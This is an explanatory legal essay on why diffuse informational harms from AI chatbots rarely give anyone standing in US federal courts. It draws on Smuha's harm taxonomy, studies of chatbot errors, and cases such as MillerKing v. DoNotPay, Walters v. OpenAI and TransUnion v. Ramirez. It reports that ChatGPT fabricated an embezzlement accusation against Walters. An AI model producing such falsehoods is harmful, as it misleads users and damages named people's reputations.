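# Legal standing and diffuse informational harms from AI

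## What a diffuse informational harm is and what a plaintiff must show

Standing is the right of a particular plaintiff to have a court hear a claim, which is separate from whether the claim is good. In the United States, federal judges derive the requirement from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". Most plaintiffs meet it without dispute because their injury is obvious, as with a driver whose leg is broken. Standing is harder to show when a harm is diffuse, meaning that it falls on so many people that each bears little of it, though the total may be large. Artificial intelligence raises this old problem in a new form, because a system that answers questions for millions of people can leave many of them slightly worse informed without giving any one of them an obvious reason to sue.

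Suppose that 100 million people use the same chatbot, and that it makes subtle errors its maker could have avoided with reasonable care, such as giving an outdated fee or a refund deadline that is off by a week. By acting on these errors, users lose an average of 50 cents each a year, or $50 million in all. No user can tell which answers cost them money, or how much. These figures are invented for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured such a loss for a real chatbot. The users will almost certainly do nothing, although a single business that lost $50 million a year to another company's carelessness would quickly call its lawyers.

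### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) divided the harms of AI by whose interest they set back. Individual harm is a wrongful setback to the interest of an identifiable person, such as someone whom a biased facial recognition system discriminates against. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, whose members may be strangers. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that society as a whole holds, beyond that sum. In the facial recognition case, even people who are never scanned have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

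In the chatbot example, the $50 million is collective harm. It is the sum of private losses, and a court could repair all of it by returning the right amount to every user. Societal harm would be a further harm that refunds could not repair. People depend on what their doctors, colleagues and fellow voters know, so even someone who has never opened the chatbot is worse off living in a slightly worse informed population. Whether the example includes any societal harm depends on facts beyond the 50 cents, such as whether the users' mistaken beliefs spread.

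Smuha gave three reasons why a legal system that relies on individuals to enforce their own rights will miss societal harm. The knowledge gap problem is that AI systems, and the ways companies use them, are opaque, so people often fail to notice that anything has happened to them, and those who do notice struggle to prove it or to establish a cause. The threshold problem is that some people know about the harm but find it too small to be worth challenging. The egocentrism problem is that a person may consent to a practice, or put up with it, in exchange for some personal gain. Doing so appears to waive that person's own protection, and it also undermines third parties who want to act on their behalf.

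Chatbot users have all three problems. They cannot find the bad answer, they would not sue over 50 cents even if they found it, and most presumably keep using the chatbot because it is worth far more to them than it costs. Continuing to use it is sensible for each of them, so "egocentrism" is perhaps a harsh word for it.

Causes are as hard to identify as victims. Smuha pointed out that societal harm tends to appear long after the system is used, and that it typically builds up through repetition. She also described a problem of "many hands" on three levels: different developers make the system's components, different people inside an organisation shape how it uses the system, and many organisations may deploy it and affect one another. She thought it virtually impossible to identify the cause at the level of the whole network, where there may be no single cause.

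### What researchers have measured

Smuha's own examples were equality, elections and the rule of law. Yang, Casper and colleagues give the broadest recent account of damage to public knowledge in *AI Epistemic Risks*, a June 2026 review. They define epistemic risks as threats to people's shared ability to form true beliefs, reason soundly and keep the information around them reliable. They describe three mechanisms of decline: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (people leaving their thinking to the machine), and feedback loops in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output, narrowing the range of ideas available to both. They expect these mechanisms to amplify one another. They also think AI could improve human reasoning to an unprecedented degree, but do not expect this to happen by default.

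Other writers stress how slow the process would be. "No single AI deployment fundamentally undermines shared knowledge," according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which locates the danger in the combined effect of many deployments. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, warns of "epistemic drift" and of people losing cognitive skills. Together, these accounts describe a chronic harm with four parts: errors accumulate, knowledge grows more uniform, AI output becomes AI input, and trust declines. The evidence for them is very uneven.

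Errors are the easiest to count. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, professional journalists judged more than 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the journalists came from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, worked in 14 languages, and assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20%. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit dates the assessment to June and July 2025, so the figures describe models that AI companies have since replaced.

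More recent tests have had mixed results. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard published a comparison in which they put 30 questions based on falsehoods from Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported for NPR that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. In the same month the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published articles about them.

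The NPR comparison also matters in a lawsuit, because damage is always measured against what would have happened otherwise. If users would have turned to a search engine that handled the same question worse, the chatbot may have left them better informed overall, despite its errors. In the invented example, the errors are avoidable, so the comparison is with the same chatbot made with more care, and the users are worse off than they would have been with that version. A real plaintiff would have to argue for that baseline against a company that would want to use a different one.

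A person who sees a wrong answer on a screen also may not believe it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the step from answer to belief in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. Some participants could consult a language model, and the researchers chose questions on which its advice would almost always be wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI withheld an answer 36% of the time, and people with access to it did so 6% of the time. In the pooled results from conditions with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, it rose with AI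 from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Money helped a little: when participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they sought the AI's advice less often, and those with access to it got more answers right. They still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do above search results. With no money at stake, people shown the advice withheld an answer about 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI. The experiments show convincingly that access to bad advice can make people both more wrong and more sure of themselves. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in daily life, because the subject was film trivia and the AI was wrong by design, whereas ordinary users get a mixture of good and bad advice. Marcoccia and colleagues leave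 open whether people become as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

Studies of large collections of text provide evidence that knowledge is growing more uniform. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They found signs that more AI text brings less semantic diversity, meaning a narrower range of content. They found no statistically significant evidence that factual accuracy fell, which complicates the view of AI text as pollution. Their study covers only English and depends on a single detector, as The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out. In science, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) draws on 41.3 million papers and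 links the adoption of AI to a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. Those papers span several eras of AI, so chatbots can account for only part of the pattern.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages, corrected for the mistakes of AI detectors, and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the two years before. Language models learn largely from the web, so the output of current models becomes part of the training data for later ones, as the feedback loop requires. But the study did not measure whether the AI text was wrong, and it counted pages whose human authors used AI only for revision. Most of the growth was on obscure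 sites, and the share among the most heavily linked domains was 11.6%.

The evidence is weakest for lost trust and lost skill. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reproduces a statement by the EBU's media director that errors in AI news answers endanger public trust, but the director was expressing a worry without measuring the effect. On skill, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a negative association between frequent AI use and critical thinking. The review treats it as unestablished whether human-like design helps cause lasting cognitive offloading, and calls for controlled and longitudinal studies.

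Chatbot use is wide enough for small effects to add up. *How much of the internet is written with AI* (Baronavski and Chavda, 2026) reports that around half of US adults use chatbots and 24% do so daily. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more, and warns policymakers that evidence on AI's risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. A judge has a harder version of this problem, because a judge needs to know what happened to the plaintiff, and nearly all the evidence above concerns populations, web pages or laboratory volunteers.

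### The federal standing test

*Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, sets out the Supreme Court's standard test for standing, which the Court took from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) and repeated in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016). A plaintiff must have suffered an injury in fact, the injury must be "fairly traceable to the challenged conduct of the defendant" (causation), and a favourable ruling must be likely to redress it (redressability).

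An injury in fact must be concrete, which means real, though it need not be physical or financial. It must also be particularized, which means that it affects the plaintiff in a personal way, and actual or imminent, as opposed to "conjectural or hypothetical". It need not be large. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that a concrete injury need be only an "identifiable trifle", so an injury of fifty cents is enough.

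Judges also use the requirement of a personal injury to turn away generalized grievances, which are complaints that a plaintiff shares with the whole public, such as that officials are not following the law. In an early example, *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), Harriet Frothingham challenged a federal programme for the health of mothers and infants, arguing that it would raise her taxes. The Supreme Court refused to decide the question because her interest in the Treasury's money was shared with millions of others and was "comparatively minute and indeterminable". The usual justification is the separation of powers. If every citizen could sue over every breach of the law, judges would end up supervising the rest of government. People with such grievances can instead take them to the officials they elect.

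A grievance is not generalized merely because many people share it. If a company poisons a reservoir and a whole city falls ill, every sick resident has her own injury, and the Court made the same point about mass torts in a footnote to *Spokeo*. Judges are distinguishing between harm to many individuals and harm to something people hold in common. Smuha drew a similar line, for other purposes, between collective and societal harm. Collective harm can pass the test because it breaks down into individual injuries, but societal harm by definition does not, so it usually fails.

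### The chatbot user in federal court

Suppose that one user sues the chatbot's maker for her 50 cents. If every user lost exactly 50 cents, she would have her trifle, because lost money is the most ordinary kind of concrete injury, the loss would be hers, and it would already have happened. But the trifle must be identifiable, and an average does not show who lost what. The total would also be $50 million if 500,000 users lost $100 each and the other 99.5 million lost nothing. The plaintiff cannot say which group she belongs to, and a judge will not find that she was injured merely because the average user was.

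The chatbot user might instead describe her injury as exposure to careless answers. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* discusses this move using the example of a data breach. The later misuse of stolen data may be unlikely, but if wrongful exposure to the risk counts as a harm in itself, the injury is certain and present. The article argues that judges should look mainly to the underlying law to decide which harms count. That approach helps her only if some law treats the exposure as a wrong, and even then the Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is an obstacle to damages for a mere risk of future harm.

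Causation is even harder to show. She cannot trace a loss to an answer she cannot find. Suppose she does find a candidate, such as a late fee she paid after asking the chatbot about a deadline. She may also have read a website that had the date wrong, or ignored a reminder from her bank. The website's text may itself have come from another company's model, which is another example of Smuha's problem of many hands. A statistician with access to enough conversations might show that the chatbot's errors cost its users $50 million, and still be unable to show that they cost this user anything. Even if she meets the "fairly traceable" standard, she will face the same difficulty at trial, where the standard for proving causation is stricter.

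Redressability is the easiest requirement for her to meet if she wants damages, since a payment of 50 cents repairs a loss of 50 cents. An order that the company fix its chatbot is harder to get, because she would have to show that she herself is likely to suffer from future errors. If her complaint were about the wider information environment, the company would also argue that an order against one chatbot would not affect any other source of AI text. That objection does not always defeat standing. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a climate case, the Supreme Court accepted a sufficient probability that its ruling would redress the injury to some extent.

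A citizen who has never used the chatbot but sues because public debate has become less accurate has a generalized grievance and will lose at once. For a user of the chatbot, part of the injury is not knowing that she was misinformed, but that same ignorance defeats her claim, and her case is weaker when the error is subtler.

### Four separate obstacles

A plaintiff in such a case faces four obstacles, and lack of standing is only one of them. The other three would remain even if the Supreme Court abandoned its standing test.

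One obstacle is that the law may recognise no injury. A citizen who regrets the decline of public knowledge faces this obstacle, and perhaps so does a user who is worse informed but has lost no money. Better evidence would not help either of them, because they need a legislature or a court to accept that people can sue over this kind of loss.

The lack of a provable cause is a problem of evidence. The user who lost $100 has an injury that any judge would recognise, but she cannot connect it to an answer from the AI. Better records could help. The company may well have logs of her conversations, but a plaintiff can usually demand such documents only after her case survives the first attempt to dismiss it, and she needs some of the facts in the logs to get that far.

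Even with perfect proof, the user would still have a negative-value claim, one that costs more to bring alone than it could return. Filing a federal complaint costs several hundred dollars before any lawyer's fees, so it would not make sense for even the unlucky user who lost $100 to sue alone. This is Smuha's threshold problem, and the solutions are financial: pooling many claims, fixing a sum that the defendant owes for each breach, or leaving the matter to a public official.

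Finally, the company may have broken no legal duty, even if it could have avoided the errors. American law has no general rule that a business must tell the public the truth. It has specific rules on fraud, defamation, false advertising and the advice professionals give their clients, and a carelessly wrong answer to a general question can fall outside all of them. In that case, a user with standing, proof and a free lawyer would still lose. Some scholars have proposed filling this gap with a duty of truthfulness, aimed at what they call "careless speech".

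Removing one obstacle can leave the others in place. Suppose Congress made AI companies pay $100 for every carelessly false answer. The statute would create a duty, and enough false answers would make a claim worth bringing. But the user would still have to find the false answers and show a federal court that they had caused her concrete harm.

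## Which AI harms reach US federal courts

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) collected and sorted 559 opinions that federal judges wrote in disputes about AI between 2006 and 2026. Most concern intellectual property or the litigants' own use of AI. Damage to public knowledge is not among the seven topics they identified.

The researchers searched GovInfo, the US government's official repository of federal documents, using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". To exclude passing mentions, they kept only opinions in which a term appeared in the first ten pages. Their last search, on 25 April 2026, returned 727 opinions. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute.

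To sort the rest, the researchers started with a list of AI policy problems by the legal scholar Ryan Calo and revised it over five rounds, reading ten randomly chosen opinions in each. They dropped parts of the list, having found, for example, no litigation over certifying that AI systems are safe and little over jobs lost to AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 then labelled the remaining opinions. As a check, two people labelled 50 opinions by hand, and the researchers calculated kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.86 for topics and 0.94 for litigants and types of AI system. In a separate check of 70 opinions, it was 0.84 for whether each party owned the AI, used it or was subject to it. These scores are high, but a random 50 opinions would include only about two on discrimination, so the check is weak evidence of accuracy on the rarer topics.

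| Topic | A typical dispute | Opinions | Share of 559 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | A party files AI-generated documents | 217 | 38.8% |
| Intellectual property | A company accuses a rival of copying its patented AI | 135 | 24.2% |
| Consumer protection | A company exaggerates what its AI can do | 86 | 15.4% |
| Data protection | An app stores facial data without consent | 43 | 7.7% |
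| Harmful conduct | Someone's negligent use of AI injures another person | 38 | 6.8% |
| Justice and equity | A hiring system rejects older applicants | 22 | 3.9% |
| Anti-competition | A platform uses AI to shut out rivals | 18 | 3.2% |

The shares in the table are percentages of all 559 opinions. Yu and Hutson also give shares of a smaller set of 469 opinions, in which intellectual property's share is higher, at 28.8%. The counts for the other harm-related topics are the same in both sets, so the smaller set must leave out 90 of the opinions on AI in legal proceedings.

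Leaving out all 217 of those opinions gives a better picture of disputes over AI itself. Individuals were the plaintiffs in 150 of the remaining 342 opinions and corporations in 138. Corporations were the defendants in 265. Companies mostly sued over property, and in 57 of the intellectual property opinions, one owner of an AI system was suing another. Individuals relied most often on consumer protection law, and in 37 opinions they had brought a class action.

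Individuals also tend to sue over an earlier step than the one that hurt them. Someone harmed by a facial recognition system may sue over the collection of her facial data, because an Illinois statute lets people sue companies that take such data without consent. Yu and Hutson explain that existing law on data collection and marketing is clearer than the law on what an AI system does afterwards. Some of these statutes also provide statutory damages, fixed sums owed for a breach without proof of the amount lost.

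### Incidents without a matching kind of lawsuit

Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, as it stood on 16 March 2026. One coder matched the database's categories to the court topics by comparing their descriptions. "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" (84 incidents, or 8.5%) and "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" (261 incidents) had no clear counterpart among the opinions. Intellectual property showed the opposite mismatch, with only two incidents in the closest database category. Discrimination accounted for 14.9% of incidents but 3.9% of the 559 opinions.

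Plaintiffs can sometimes sue over disinformation, the category closest to epistemic harm. In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, the plaintiffs sued over robocalls that used AI to imitate Joe Biden's voice. The case concerns disinformation by any ordinary standard, but it appears under consumer protection because the plaintiffs relied on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls. A person who received one of the calls could complain about the call itself, regardless of its effect on the election.

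Other suits may be missing from the collection because some judges write "algorithm" or "automated decision system" without using either search term. Many suits also end in a settlement or go to private arbitration without a written opinion, and others are in state courts. Yu and Hutson suggest that some harms lack a clear legal counterpart, and also that people have not used generative AI for long enough for many disputes to reach a federal judge. New cases will fill part of the gap over time only if the second explanation is right, and the study cannot show whether it is.

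Companies may also make amends before anyone sues, but the available evidence suggests this is uncommon. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from another public database and found that 15% led to any kind of remedy and 6% mentioned compensation. The study relied mainly on news reports, so it would have missed most private settlements.

There is also no count of how many AI suits failed for lack of standing. Yu and Hutson report that defendants often win on preliminary grounds such as standing, arbitration clauses and Section 230, but they did not try to measure how often each ground succeeds. Section 230 is the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. In *Force v. Facebook*, one of their examples, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims over Facebook's recommendation of content linked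 to terrorist attacks, so the court never decided whether the algorithm had caused any harm.

### A law firm that could not point to a lost client

DoNotPay, which called itself "The World's First Robot Lawyer" but had no licence to practise law, charged subscribers $36 for two months of AI-generated legal documents and advice. In March 2023 MillerKing, a six-lawyer Chicago firm, sued it on behalf of a proposed class of all US law firms. MillerKing relied mainly on the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising, and alleged that DoNotPay's claims had drawn clients away from real lawyers and damaged their goodwill. In *MillerKing LLC v. DoNotPay Inc* (2023), the federal district court for the Southern District of Illinois dismissed the case for lack of standing.

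Lost business counts as an injury in fact, but MillerKing had not described any. Its complaint listed no lost revenue or added expense, and no client who had left, considered leaving or even heard of DoNotPay. DoNotPay said it had taken on hundreds of thousands of parking ticket cases, but MillerKing did not allege that those customers would otherwise have hired a law firm, and many would presumably have just paid the ticket. On reputation, the complaint mentioned customers who were unhappy with DoNotPay, but nobody who had blamed MillerKing or lawyers in general.

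MillerKing therefore asked the court to infer a loss. It pointed to DoNotPay's rapid growth, but the court answered that a plaintiff's injury cannot rest solely on a defendant's gain. MillerKing also argued that courts can presume a business loses sales when a direct competitor makes false statements. Another federal court had drawn that inference for two sellers of nearly identical collagen supplements, because a customer won by a false claim would quite likely have bought from the rival instead. The Illinois court thought that DoNotPay, an online document service, and MillerKing, a firm whose lawyers appear before judges, were too different to support the same inference. Suing on behalf of every law firm in the country did not help, because it made the alleged harm larger without showing that it had reached MillerKing.

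The firm also alleged that the unlicensed practice of law was causing "irreparable harm to many citizens, as well as to the judicial system itself". This allegation came closest in the complaint to describing a societal harm, and the court found that it showed no particularized harm to MillerKing.

Eleven days later, in a second order in *MillerKing, LLC v. DoNotPay, Inc* (2023), Chief Judge Nancy Rosenstengel agreed with the firm that a dismissal for lack of standing can never bar a plaintiff from suing again, because a court without jurisdiction cannot rule on the merits. Her rulings therefore did not decide whether DoNotPay's advertising was false.

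The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, could act against DoNotPay without identifying a client lost to the company. In September 2024 it announced a complaint alleging that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one. The final order requires the company to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without sufficient evidence (FTC, 2025). MillerKing's complaint put DoNotPay's subscribers at about 250,000 in June 2021. Divided among that many people, the payment is about 77 cents each, too little to justify an individual lawsuit.

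### A named man whose only reader did not believe the lie

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate, had no trouble showing that a false statement was about him. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, ChatGPT summarised the lawsuit accurately when Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint. When he gave it a link instead, it responded that it could not read documents online. After he tried repeatedly, it produced an invented account in which Walters was the foundation's treasurer and was accused of embezzlement. Riehl already had a copy of the complaint, and within an hour and a half he knew the accusation was false.

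Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court. He could sue because ChatGPT had named him in a false statement to another person, and courts have long recognised harm to reputation as an injury. Walters (2025) pointed out in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that Georgia law also treats a false accusation of a crime as "libel per se", for which a plaintiff need not prove a particular loss.

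Walters's case ended up in state court, where Article III does not apply, for a reason unrelated to his injury. OpenAI had moved it to federal court, arguing that the parties were citizens of different states. The federal judge ordered the company to name every member of the firms that owned it and establish each one's citizenship, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog that quotes the order. *ChatGPT Defamation Suit Gets Sent Back to Georgia State Court* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) reports that the judge sent the case back because OpenAI would not provide more detail. If the case had stayed in federal court, Walters might have faced the hard question of whether an accusation injured him if its only reader did not believe it.

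Walters still lost in Georgia. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on three grounds, each sufficient on its own. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, OpenAI's disclaimers and what Riehl already knew. It found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone that it had met the stricter standard of fault for public figures. Walters had also admitted in his deposition that the statement did not harm him, which defeated his argument that the court should presume damages.

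In his brief, Walters had attacked the disclaimers by comparing ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and then tells it anyway. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the case was terrible, but he also noted that suits of this kind are pointless if such disclaimers are enough to prevent liability. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts can keep assuming users are sceptical as AI becomes more trusted. Riehl, who had the real complaint to check against, was more sceptical than the participants in the film trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. But a reader who believes a false accusation has no reason to tell its victim that a chatbot made a mistake, so victims may find the more damaging cases harder to discover.

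Defamation law would not help the hypothetical chatbot user, since an outdated refund deadline is not a statement about anyone's character. The ruling on negligence is more relevant to her. Walters had argued that it was careless to release a model known to produce false information. The court said this would make a developer liable for every error, however hard it had tried to prevent them, and faulted him for offering no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. A Georgia trial court's view of defamation does not bind other courts, but a user suing over careless answers should expect to need the same kind of evidence. Goldman adds that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

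### Harms that companies do not report to investors

Lawsuits are one way harm to other people becomes a cost to the company responsible. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings are a rough guide to which harms they think could cost them money. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) draws on 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. The researchers used two Claude models to sort the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filings from both before and after the incident, they then checked whether the company had disclosed the relevant type of risk at either time.

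Companies had not disclosed the relevant risk for half of the 1,901 incidents. The figure was 33% for system failures, such as security flaws and false output, and 98% for what the researchers call social system harms, which include damage to the information ecosystem and to democratic processes. Companies had disclosed the risk for none of the 65 incidents involving the information ecosystem and for two of the 64 involving disinformation and surveillance. The gap was smaller when Allmendinger and colleagues sorted incidents by victim. Companies had not disclosed the risk for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations and 78% of those that harmed society. The same chatbot error could count as either kind of harm. A company that warns investors about inaccurate answers has disclosed a product failure, but not what those answers may do to public knowledge.

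Large companies disclose more types of risk than small ones, so some of the pattern could be due to chance. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 29% of social system harms, compared with the 1% observed. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that people who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or seek compensation, whereas harm to the public at large rarely gives any one person a claim.

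The explanation is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. Companies also failed to disclose more than half of the discrimination and privacy incidents, even though those victims had legal claims available. Social system harms almost never appeared in filings, even when the victims were identifiable. In one incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets could presumably measure their losses, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed no matching type of risk in its filings. The loss may have been too small to matter to Alphabet's investors, or the outlets may have had no good legal claim. Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures, not costs, so they could not tell whether a missing risk cost the company little or merely went unreported. They also had to leave out companies not registered with the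 SEC, including OpenAI.

Few companies changed their filings much after an incident, and those that changed their products usually did so under outside pressure. Meta, for example, stopped using face recognition on Facebook in November 2021. Earlier that year a judge had approved its $650 million settlement of privacy claims in Illinois.

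## A credit-file error that harmed no one yet: TransUnion v. Ramirez

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court limited who can collect statutory damages in federal court. These damages seem well suited to small harms, because the plaintiff does not have to prove how much she lost. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of the nine justices that she must have suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has given her the right to sue. As in the chatbot example, a company was careless with information about thousands of people, most of whom could not show that the carelessness had affected them.

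TransUnion is one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, which compile files on consumers and sell reports to banks, landlords and car dealers. In 2002 it began selling an extra service that checked each consumer's name against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom Americans generally may not do business. The software compared only first and last names. In an earlier case, a jury had punished the company for flagging a woman born in 1944 as a match for someone born in 1971. TransUnion responded by requiring the names to match exactly and by calling people a "potential match" instead of a match, but it still did not compare birth dates.

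In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told him that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car instead. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, it sent a copy that left out the terrorist-list alert, then a letter that mentioned the possible match but did not explain his rights.

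Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. A consumer can recover $100 to $1,000 for a wilful breach without proving a loss, plus punitive damages. He sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent similar mailings between January and July 2011. The two sides agreed before trial that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them, including Ramirez, to potential creditors in those seven months. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but the agreement recorded no business that had received it in that period.

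The jury set statutory damages at $984.22 a person and added punitive damages of $6,353.08, which came to more than $60 million for the whole class. An appeals court cut the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, reducing the total to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had standing to sue over TransUnion's careless procedures and only Ramirez had standing to sue over the mailings. At the reduced award per person, those 1,853 people would receive about $9 million in total.

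### From Spokeo to the "close relationship" test

The Court had taken a step in this direction in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), another case under the same Act. A man sued a website for publishing a profile of him with inaccurate personal information. The appeals court let him proceed because the website had violated his own statutory rights and not just other people's. The Supreme Court held that this made his injury particularized but did not make it concrete, and sent the case back. Its example of an error that would hardly harm anyone was an incorrect zip code.

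In *Spokeo*, as Judge Jed Rakoff recounted in *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the Court wrote that both history and the judgment of Congress matter in deciding whether an intangible harm is real. It left open how much weight Congress's judgment should carry. Five years later, in *TransUnion*, the Court made history the main test.

Under that test, a plaintiff must show a harm as well as a breach of a statute. Congress can forbid something and let people sue over it, but, in Kavanaugh's words, "an injury in law is not an injury in fact". Physical injuries and lost money readily qualify. An intangible harm qualifies if it has a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally let people sue over, such as damage to reputation or the disclosure of private information. The match need not be exact. Congress may also "elevate" an existing harm that had no legal remedy,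 but it may not declare something harmless to be an injury. Judges make the final decision about whether a harm is real.

A plaintiff who faces an imminent and substantial risk of future harm can ask for an order to prevent it. But she generally cannot collect damages for that risk unless the harm has since happened or her exposure to the risk has itself hurt her in some other way.

### Why an unread falsehood did not count

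The plaintiffs compared the alerts with defamation, the same claim that Walters later brought against OpenAI. The Court accepted the comparison for the 1,853 people who TransUnion had told businesses might be terrorists or drug traffickers. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was misleading but not literally false, but the Court thought the harm of being called a potential terrorist was close enough to the harm of being called a terrorist.

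Defamation requires publication, meaning that the false statement reaches someone other than the person it describes. Kavanaugh compared the remaining 6,332 files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The plaintiffs answered that TransUnion's own employees and the firms that printed its mail had handled the information. The Court held that they had raised this argument too late, and added that courts generally want evidence that somebody read a document and did not merely process it. This remark may come to matter more than it did in 2021, because software now handles so much text that nobody reads.

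The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion could have sent out their alerts at any time. Kavanaugh answered with the example of a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, she has no claim for damages, however dangerous the drive was. He also noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the 6,332 knew about the alerts, so if they won, many of them would first learn of their "injury" when they received a cheque for damages. He left open whether anxiety about a known risk could be a concrete harm.

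Some of the 6,332 had probably suffered the same harm as Ramirez. Their agreement with TransUnion covered only seven of the 46 months for which the law let them claim. People usually request their credit file when planning a purchase or a loan, so creditors may well have seen many of these alerts in the other 39 months. The Court called this a serious argument but held that the plaintiffs had to prove it at trial, and said their lawyers could have tried to contact the people concerned. The ruling therefore rests partly on missing evidence and does not establish that the 6,332 were unharmed.

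The claims over the mailings are closer to the chatbot example because they concern what people were told. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that anyone except Ramirez had opened the two envelopes, been confused by them, or would have tried to correct their file if the letter had been clearer. The Court described the defect as one of format. It also rejected an argument based on informational injury, the harm of being denied information one is legally entitled to receive, partly because the plaintiffs had shown no adverse effect.

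### The dissents and the majority's reply

Justice Clarence Thomas, a conservative, wrote the main dissent in *TransUnion*, and the Court's three liberals joined it. He argued that in the early United States, whether a plaintiff had to show damage depended on whom the duty was owed to. A landowner could sue a trespasser without showing damage, because the trespasser had violated the landowner's own right. Someone suing over a duty owed to the whole community, such as a duty not to overgraze public land, had to show damage as well. In 1790 the First Congress let copyright holders collect fixed sums without proving they had lost money, and the Court did not speak of "injury in fact" until 1970. TransUnion owed its duties under the Act to each consumer, so Thomas thought all 8,185 could sue.

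Justice Thomas also thought the plaintiffs should win under the majority's own standard. TransUnion had sent alerts about nearly a quarter of the class in seven months, and he asked what percentage would show a sufficient risk of harm if that did not. He cited old libel cases in which communicating a statement to a telegraph company or a stenographer counted as publication.

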